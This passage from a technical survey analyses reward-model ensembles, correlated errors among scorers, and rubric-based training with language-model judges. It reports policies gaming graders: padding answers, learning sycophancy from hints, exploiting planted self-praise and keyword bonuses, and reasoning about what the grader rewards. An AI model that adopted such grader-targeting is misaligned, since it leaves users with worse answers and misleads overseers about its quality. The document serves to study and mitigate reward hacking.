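The minimum ignores a lone overestimate completely, but it is a noisier estimate than the mean. If five scorers have independent normal errors with variance σ², the error variance is 0.20σ² for the mean and 0.45σ² for the minimum. The minimum is also 1.16σ too low on average. This bias is an advantage when the scorers are more erratic on some outputs than on others, because it lowers the noisiest scores most, which roughly corrects for the optimizer's curse. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the minimum and found it inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

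Reward models have no fixed zero, so each ensemble member can have its own constant added to all its scores for a prompt. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but they make the minimum and the median meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

### The limit on what averaging can do

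Suppose that each member's error has variance σ² and that any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and averaging divides the total by n²:

Var(average error) = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²)/n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first doesn't change. So if r is zero or more, the variance can't fall below rσ², however many scorers the developer adds.

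| Correlation r | 1 scorer | 5 scorers | 20 scorers | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The figures are multiples of σ². At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers removes 40% of the variance, and adding fifteen more removes only another 7.5 percentage points. Keeping five scorers but reducing their correlation to 0.2 removes more variance than adding any number of scorers correlated at 0.5.

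In the normal model from the previous section, if true quality has a variance of 1 and a scorer's error has a variance of 0.25, 20% of each gain in score is error. Averaging five such scorers with independent errors reduces this to 5%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 13%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 11%.

A developer can't measure r once and rely on it, because r depends on the outputs being scored. Five scorers may make different mistakes on ordinary answers and still all overrate the same strange one. Checking for disagreement doesn't reveal such an error, because the scorers agree.

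### Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-score experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and most proxies 44 million. They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to simulate how often human annotators disagree.

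With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. The plain mean overoptimised on noisy labels, as expected if one badly mistaken member can still raise it.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger reward models and more data.

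The experimental design favoured ensembles, which looked like a nearly complete solution in these results. The same gold model labelled the training data and scored the results. If that model had a flaw that people would object to, such as overrating confident prose, the proxies would learn the same flaw, and the gold score would count more confident prose as better.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons. They first pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully and writing summaries that stick to the facts of a news article. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

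The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations below one point. But when one model picked the best of several outputs, models from other pretraining runs gave its picks clearly lower scores than it did. Models that shared its pretraining run gave them much higher scores than models from other runs did, so they had evidently inherited some of the same errors. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time on the first two tasks, and using larger models didn't eliminate the differences between runs.

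Ensembles of five reward models outperform single reward models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds outperform those with different fine-tuning seeds. The correlation formula predicts the second result, since separate pretraining lowers the correlation r. Separate pretraining also takes much more compute, because the developer has to pretrain five models instead of fine-tuning one pretrained model five times.

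Some flaws remained even with the better ensembles. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote overly short summaries, those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. In one case, every ensemble member gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Using different seeds can't remove a pattern that all the models learn from the same human comparisons. If annotators tend to prefer longer summaries, training pushes each reward model towards that preference, whatever its starting parameters.

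New comparisons can correct such a pattern. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. The policy then trained on the newest reward model alone, the mean score from all the reward models so far, their minimum score, or a single model made by averaging their parameters. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues.

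These four options performed much alike, and the choice of training data mattered far more. Reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did much better than those trained on the latest round or on a sample of constant size. The combination rule probably mattered less because the newest model, if trained on all the data, already captures most of what the older ones learned. The new comparisons also include answers that exploit the previous model's errors, so they can correct errors that the whole ensemble shares. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth whatever the combination rule. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

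### Panels of language models

Prompted judges also make overlapping mistakes, even when a developer combines models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best available judges may make a panel less diverse.

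Shared errors matter most when a judge works out its own answer and compares it with the policy's. Suppose that when both answers are wrong, they match 60% of the time. The judge then accepts the policy's mistake in 60% of those cases. A second judge that makes the same errors would accept the same mistakes, so the panel would look more certain without being more reliable.

The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the correlation r. For a panel that gives pass/fail verdicts, r depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same outputs. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of outputs. If instead the judges all reach the same verdict for a shared reason on half of the outputs, and judge independently on the other half, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5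 and the majority is wrong on 12.9% of outputs. Adding more judges can't bring this below 10%.

### Why training finds the shared errors

The 10% figure applies to unselected outputs. Training makes shared errors more common, and an equation from evolutionary biology describes how fast. The equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the change in a population's average for a trait, such as tail length, between parents and offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models.

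Let t(y) measure some trait of output y, for example 1 if it ends with a confident sentence and 0 if it doesn't. An update changes the policy from π to π′. Write ω(y) = π′(y)/π(y) for the factor by which it changes each output's probability. The new average of the trait is

Σ π′(y)t(y) = Σ π(y)ω(y)t(y) = E[ωt],

where E is the average under the old policy. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1. Subtracting the old average gives

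ΔT = E[ωt] − E[ω]E[t] = Cov(ω, t).

A trait therefore grows by its covariance with reinforcement. (The full equation has a second term for traits inside the network, whose value for a given output can change during the update. For traits of the text, this term is zero.)

The equation extends easily to several scorers. Suppose a small update multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηS(y)) and rescales, where S = Σ wᵢsᵢ is the weighted sum of the scores and η is the step size. Ignoring terms in η², ω is 1 + η(S − E[S]), and so

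ΔT ≈ η Cov(S, t) = η Σ wᵢ Cov(sᵢ, t).

Each scorer adds its covariance with the trait, multiplied by its weight. A real network can't adjust every output separately, but the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. A small plain gradient step therefore still changes the trait by the weighted sum of the changes each scorer would cause alone. GRPO's rescaling changes the weights, as described earlier.

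For a yes-or-no trait present in a share p of outputs, suppose scorer i gives outputs with the trait δᵢ more points on average. The covariance between the trait and scorer i's score is p(1 − p)δᵢ, and the log-odds of the trait rise by about η Σ wᵢδᵢ per update. If one of four scorers, each with a weight of 0.25, overrates a phrase by 0.1 points, and all four overrate confident endings by 0.1 points, confident endings spread four times as fast on the log-odds scale. If each trait starts in 1% of answers, the phrase has reached about 3% by the time confident endings reach 50%. If one scorer adds points for a trait and another with equal weight subtracts the same number, their effects cancel and the trait doesn't spread.

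Averaging partly cancels errors made by a single scorer, but training a policy on the average rewards shared errors in full at every update. This is the main difference between a trained policy and a random sample of outputs. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement doesn't help, because a trait that raises every score by the same amount raises the minimum by that amount and leaves the disagreement unchanged.

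### Traits that spread without a scoring error

The covariance in the Price equation needn't come from a scorer's mistake. The main experiment by Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, and the scoring was exact. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts included a hint, which was an answer that "another person" had suggested. In different runs the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

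They then measured *sycophancy*, here the habit of adopting whatever answer the user mentions, on 512 questions with false hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every false hint. Models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up with sycophancy close to zero. The sum of the covariances over training matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

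During training, the hints were right half the time, so following them earned twice as much reward as guessing among four options, and hint-following correlated with correctness. On the test questions, following the hint always gave a wrong answer, but the model still came to do it more often, because what it learned from the training questions also changed its behaviour on the test questions. A developer who looked only at the correlation between score and sycophancy on such test questions would have expected sycophancy to decline.

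An ensemble can reduce errors in measuring correctness, but sycophancy in this experiment came from the training questions, so five perfect correctness scorers would have had the same effect as one. Making the hints less reliable removed the sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. For most traits, this would require another learned scorer, which would have its own errors.

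For traits of the text, the equation is an identity that no experiment could refute, so its close match to the results is less impressive than it looks. The experiments showed instead that the covariance can be estimated well from about 2,000 sampled answers per update. The same method worked for 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during training on word problems, where predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, but levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation accounts for changes after they happen but doesn't forecast them, because ω is known only after the update.

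### Strategies that work for every scorer

A trick that fools one correctness scorer may fail on another, but some strategies earn credit from almost any scorer. One is to work out what the scorer rewards and produce that.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) offers a framework for such questions, the *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of task together with their grading).

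A simpler model, in *Physics of RL*, helps to explain why. Suppose a policy reasons about how to get reward in a share p of its attempts at a task. These attempts earn A on average and the others earn B, so the expected reward is

pA + (1 − p)B.

Suppose a model reasons about reward with probability p, and its average reward is A when it does and B when it doesn't. The slope of its expected reward with respect to the log-odds of p is p(1 − p)(A − B), which is the covariance of a yes-or-no trait with reward. Reasoning about reward therefore becomes more common as long as A is larger than B. Ordinary practice at the task raises B and may eliminate the difference.

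Suppose practice closes the gap after 1,000 updates on a task, practice on one task doesn't help with any other, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely. With 10,000 updates split evenly among five tasks, each task gets 2,000, and the gap closes halfway through training. With fifty tasks, each gets only 200, so the gap never closes and the habit keeps spreading until training ends. In the model's simulations, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

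Variety needn't favour reasoning about reward if such reasoning brings no early advantage, or if ordinary skills carry over just as well. A policy can also learn which actions earn high reward without representing reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a verbal argument for the general strategy, saying that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere because it reinforces widely applicable patterns in more situations.

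The evidence from real training runs is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a run without safety training. Each version was fine-tuned on invented documents about what its grader favoured and what someone else, such as its users, wanted instead. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Neither experiment varied the number of scorers, so we can only infer that what applies to varied tasks also applies to varied scorers. If it does, a more diverse ensemble would make fixed tricks less effective, but the model would still have the same incentive to study the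 grader.

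## Training against long lists of criteria graded by a language model

Many developers now write a separate rubric for each prompt and have a language model grade answers against it. This lets them train models on open-ended questions whose answers can't be checked exactly, and anyone can see which criteria an answer failed. The rubrics are often long. In the training data for *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), medical rubrics have 8 to 67 criteria, about 30 on average.

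The policy writes several answers to a prompt. The judge reads each one alongside the list and returns a verdict gₖ for every criterion k, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights wₖ, the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met,

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them.

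A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 |
| Names the tablets that can strain the kidneys when taken with ibuprofen, and explains the risk | 6 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller | 4 |
| Uses clear language | 3 |
| Mentions other side effects | 2 |

An answer that meets the criteria on blood pressure, the pharmacist and clear language scores 12/20, or 0.6. The score is a weighted sum, so clear language and a list of other side effects together add as many points as the warning about blood pressure.

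### When the judge is too lenient

The most detailed study of what goes wrong in this kind of training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models that played no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided reference verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92% of the time in both.

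Every 25 updates, the study took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates wouldn't be zero even if the policy stopped changing, because the sampled answers and the judge's mistakes vary between checkpoints, so the rise under the weak judge is more informative than the level. GPT-4o-mini's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with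 the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The training judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria, taking the panel's verdicts as correct. In 36.0% of these cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, the judge counted something as present when the answer only implied it or left it out. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Whether combining the two judges helps depends on whether they were wrong about the same answers, which these proportions don't measure.

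The ibuprofen rubric has a compound criterion of this sort. An answer that scored 0.6 still deserves 0.6 if it adds the names of the tablets but no explanation. A lenient judge gives it 0.9, so training favours lists of tablet names.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers were without the rubric:

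Δ = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)] per token.

Δ rises towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it had the rubric. Within each run, Δ and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The experiment also showed how much of the problem came from not having the criteria. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubric, while the policy trained by the weak judge never passed 0.38 without it.

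### Accurate grading of an incomplete list

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members who graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models, grading without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

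| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on errors or other faults it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers nearly tripled in length, and the share of "contain this" criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain for safety disclaimers. The share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

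The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. Answers that met more of the "contain this" criteria tended to have more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The graders without a rubric also had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and mark down an answer that listed many items and got several wrong. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favoured the original model, so the 78.4% is partly a result of the grading instructions.

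### Why unscored qualities suffer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about optimising some of the things people value while leaving others unscored. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- The state of the world s has L attributes. True utility U(s) is continuous and increases with every one of them.
- The score is also continuous and increasing, but depends on only J attributes, where J is less than L.
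- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The optimiser moves through feasible states until the score approaches its highest possible value.

If the optimiser reaches a final state, every unscored attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute.

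This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact* (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, if an unscored attribute can fall low enough, optimisation eventually pushes utility below u.

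The set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, so it contains a state s* with the highest score in the set. Lowering an unscored attribute from s* frees resources to raise a scored one, so some feasible state scores higher than s*. Every feasible state that scores higher than s* must have utility below u, because otherwise it would be in the set. As the score approaches its maximum, the optimiser ends up among these states and stays there.

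Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can total at most 100. Suppose the system scores only revenue and engagement, which start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. If the two values in each pair stay equal, utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the unscored pair reaches zero. It falls no further because negative values also use up resources when squared, which breaks the assumption that C always increases. The example therefore shows utility rising and then falling, but not the theorem's unlimited loss.

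For an assistant, the limited resource might be the reader's attention, which completeness and conciseness both use. The pattern in the Scale AI experiment fits this, but the experiment does not test the theorem, which describes the end point of unlimited optimisation. Real training stops early and often has a KL penalty. The medical rubrics also gave accuracy some weight, and accuracy need not compete with completeness as directly as brevity does.

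A milder result holds without optimising anything to its limit. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), an agent divides limited effort between qualities, driven partly by a score and partly by the designer's real goals. Wang and Huang prove that the agent gives unscored qualities no more effort than the designer would want, and usually less. They also claim that this distortion grows without bound as agents get more tools, because the number of qualities grows faster than anyone can score them, but this doesn't follow. Suppose all qualities matter equally, the score and the real goals have equal influence, and the level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. Each unscored quality then gets 40% of its ideal effort when five of ten are scored, but 98.5% when five of 1,000 are scored, because the five scored qualities take little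 effort away from so many others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to prevent the optimiser from changing unscored attributes, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The second is to keep updating the score so that it covers whatever matters most in the current state. For rubrics, the second remedy would mean rewriting the list as the policy changes.

### How much of the harm comes from adding up

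*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the harm to the weighted sum and disputes the view that missing criteria explain it. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage, the score on detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on criteria agreed on by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text.

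The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point.

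They then put the same criteria, word for word, into groups that counted only if an answer met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. In a group of four equally weighted, independent criteria, improving one is worth half as much as when the criteria are simply added up if the answer meets each of the others half the time, and nearly three times as much if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore shifts reward from isolated easy points to completing groups.

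The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description that names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. It scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, better than the weighted sum on both but still far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Using a weighted sum therefore causes only part of the harm. Missing criteria also contribute, as with the needless test, which no criterion forbade.

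The method may also make false credit more likely, because the judge gives one verdict per group. Each group becomes a compound criterion, and partly met compound criteria were the most common source of false credit in the Scale AI study. Asking for a verdict on each criterion and combining the verdicts in code would probably be safer.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly what the judge's biases are, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They raised the judge's score by 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature. The feature was particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or explicit self-praise. Any increase in the feature beyond what the original judge rewards must then come from the bonus.

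They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began at these steps:

| Planted bias | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Not exploited | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The order matched how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. Blessings and certain words appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise appeared mostly in bad ones. The covariance equation from the previous section predicts this, because points lost with the original judge offset part of the bonus and slow the feature's spread. There were only six runs, but the order also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were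 too rare at the start for the policy to find in time.

Training on health questions without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A single flaw in a judge can therefore more than cancel the benefit of training, even when the rest of the judge's scoring is unchanged.

### Scoring a random part of the list

Rubric Dropout is meant to make such shortcuts less reliable. At each step, it removes a random fraction f of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three, and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to a separate set of questions with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used the grades from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold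 score.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper in science. Late in training, every science answer ran to the length limit, and most of the text was headings and placeholder lists.

| 8-billion-parameter model | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
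|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science: gold score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science: points lost from peak to step 600 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

Dropout raised the gold score late in training by up to 7 points and hardly changed the score on the training rubrics. But the science score still fell more than 16 points from its peak, so stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did.

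The formulas in the paper help to explain why dropout reduces the decline without removing it. Suppose an answer leads its group's average on criterion k by δₖ, and each criterion stays in with probability 1 − f. Before GRPO's rescaling, its total lead then has

mean (1 − f) Σ wₖδₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead by the same factor, so it still rewards the same shortcuts. Its only other effect is to add noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. If one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four, 50% dropout gives both an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition for the effect, not as an established mechanism. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*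 (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of a rubric.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria test the same requirement, independent 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. Block dropout raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons.

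Most of these figures come from single runs, and scores can vary considerably between runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of dropout twice. Two runs of independent dropout with the same settings scored 26.2 and 23.1, a difference as large as the biggest gain from dropout in medicine. Block dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, so it did worse than independent dropout in one comparison and better in the other. The science results for the larger model are more convincing.

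### Judging the judges

None of the gold judges is ground truth. In the Scale AI study, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and requiring the panel to be unanimous gave about 80. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3 and 74.5. Since the panel and the strong judge agreed with the experts about equally well, the panel wasn't clearly right when it rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had credited, and the strong judge's rates of 15% to 28% may be too high. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because its rate rose during training and the HealthBench score fell.

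Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge can't make its scores fall while the proxy's scores rise. But a bias that depends on the style of the answers could have that effect if the policy's style changed during training.

Whether training appears to help can depend on the judge and the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared answers from before and after training on science rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. Both judges mostly preferred the untrained model on medical questions and almost always preferred the trained one on writing.

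Some failures are obvious even without a gold judge. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, which the evidence didn't give. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved there was no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, and an honest one scored 36. Across eleven rubric-writing models, such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. But on a harder set of 45 questions, replacing the final checker raised the measured success rate from 33% to 76% or 67%, depending on the replacement, even though the rubrics, answers and scores stayed the same.

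These experiments can therefore show that a particular defect exists, that training exploits a planted bias, and that one method does better than another under the same judges. They can't show how often rubric training makes answers worse for readers. More direct evidence would come from having clinicians blindly compare answers from before and after training.

### Longer lists or better ones

A policy tends to neglect whatever the rubric leaves out, which is a reason to add criteria. However, each new criterion is another target with its own grading errors, and it reduces the influence of the others. Suppose a developer adds ten criteria to the ibuprofen rubric, each with a weight of 2 and each rewarding the mention of a further topic. The total weight doubles to 40, and the criterion on kidney damage falls from 30% of the reward to 15%. An answer that misses it can now make up the loss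 by mentioning three of the new topics.

There is little direct evidence about the effect of a criteria list's length alone. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained four versions of a model that differed only in rubric size and found that the effect depended on the task. In the medical dropout runs, removing 60% of the criteria at each step gave a gold score 0.5 points lower than removing none, but this difference could easily be chance.

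Repairing a list of criteria may help more than extending it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one language model to write an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric until the answer fails. The process repeats for up to seven rounds before training starts. In one example, an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia passed a rubric about the capital of France, and the repair added a check on the location.

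The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a full bad answer.

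*Rubric Armor* doesn't track proxy and gold scores through training, so the evidence that repair prevents overoptimisation is indirect. In the Paris example, the new check catches a wrong continent but not a wrong population or river. Criteria against general faults, such as "contains no false claims", cover far more but require the judge to check everything in the answer.

The most useful extra criteria are probably those that penalise faults the policy has started to exploit, and the least useful are those that repeat or embellish existing ones. One of the medical rubrics in the dropout experiments has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It requires a brief answer that stays on the age range, but also a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section on the upper age limit, the exact phrase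 "ligament laxity", and two names for the condition at least twice each. A policy can easily learn to include all of these additions, but it can hardly do so and keep the answer brief.

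## When all constraints can be met together, and when they cannot

Perhaps no answer meets all sixteen criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric, and in that case no amount of training will produce one.

For a given prompt, the *feasible set* consists of the outputs that meet every constraint. Write Cᵢ for the outputs that meet constraint i, for example those that score at least τᵢ on quality i. With k constraints the feasible set is

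F_k = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_k,

and with one more it is F_k ∩ C_{k+1}, which lies inside F_k. Adding a constraint can therefore shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. The constraints are *jointly satisfiable* if the set contains at least one output.

Of the five answers to the ibuprofen question, only Solid meets all four minimum scores. Requiring at least 0.70 for correctness removes Breezy, 0.60 for completeness removes Terse, 0.40 for brevity removes Lecture, and 0.75 for caution removes Even. Raising the correctness minimum to 0.85 changes nothing, because Solid scores 0.90, but raising the brevity minimum to 0.60 removes Solid too, so none of the five passes. A sixth answer that nobody has written yet might still pass.

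Constraints can lower the main objective long before they become impossible to meet. For linear constraints on averages, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the best achievable value of the main objective falls or stays level as the thresholds rise. If a threshold rises in equal steps, each step lowers that value by at least as much as the one before.

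The feasible set may be empty because the requirements contradict each other, or because they compete for something limited, such as the length of the answer. Errors in the scorers can also make a non-empty set look empty, or the reverse.

### Requirements that contradict each other

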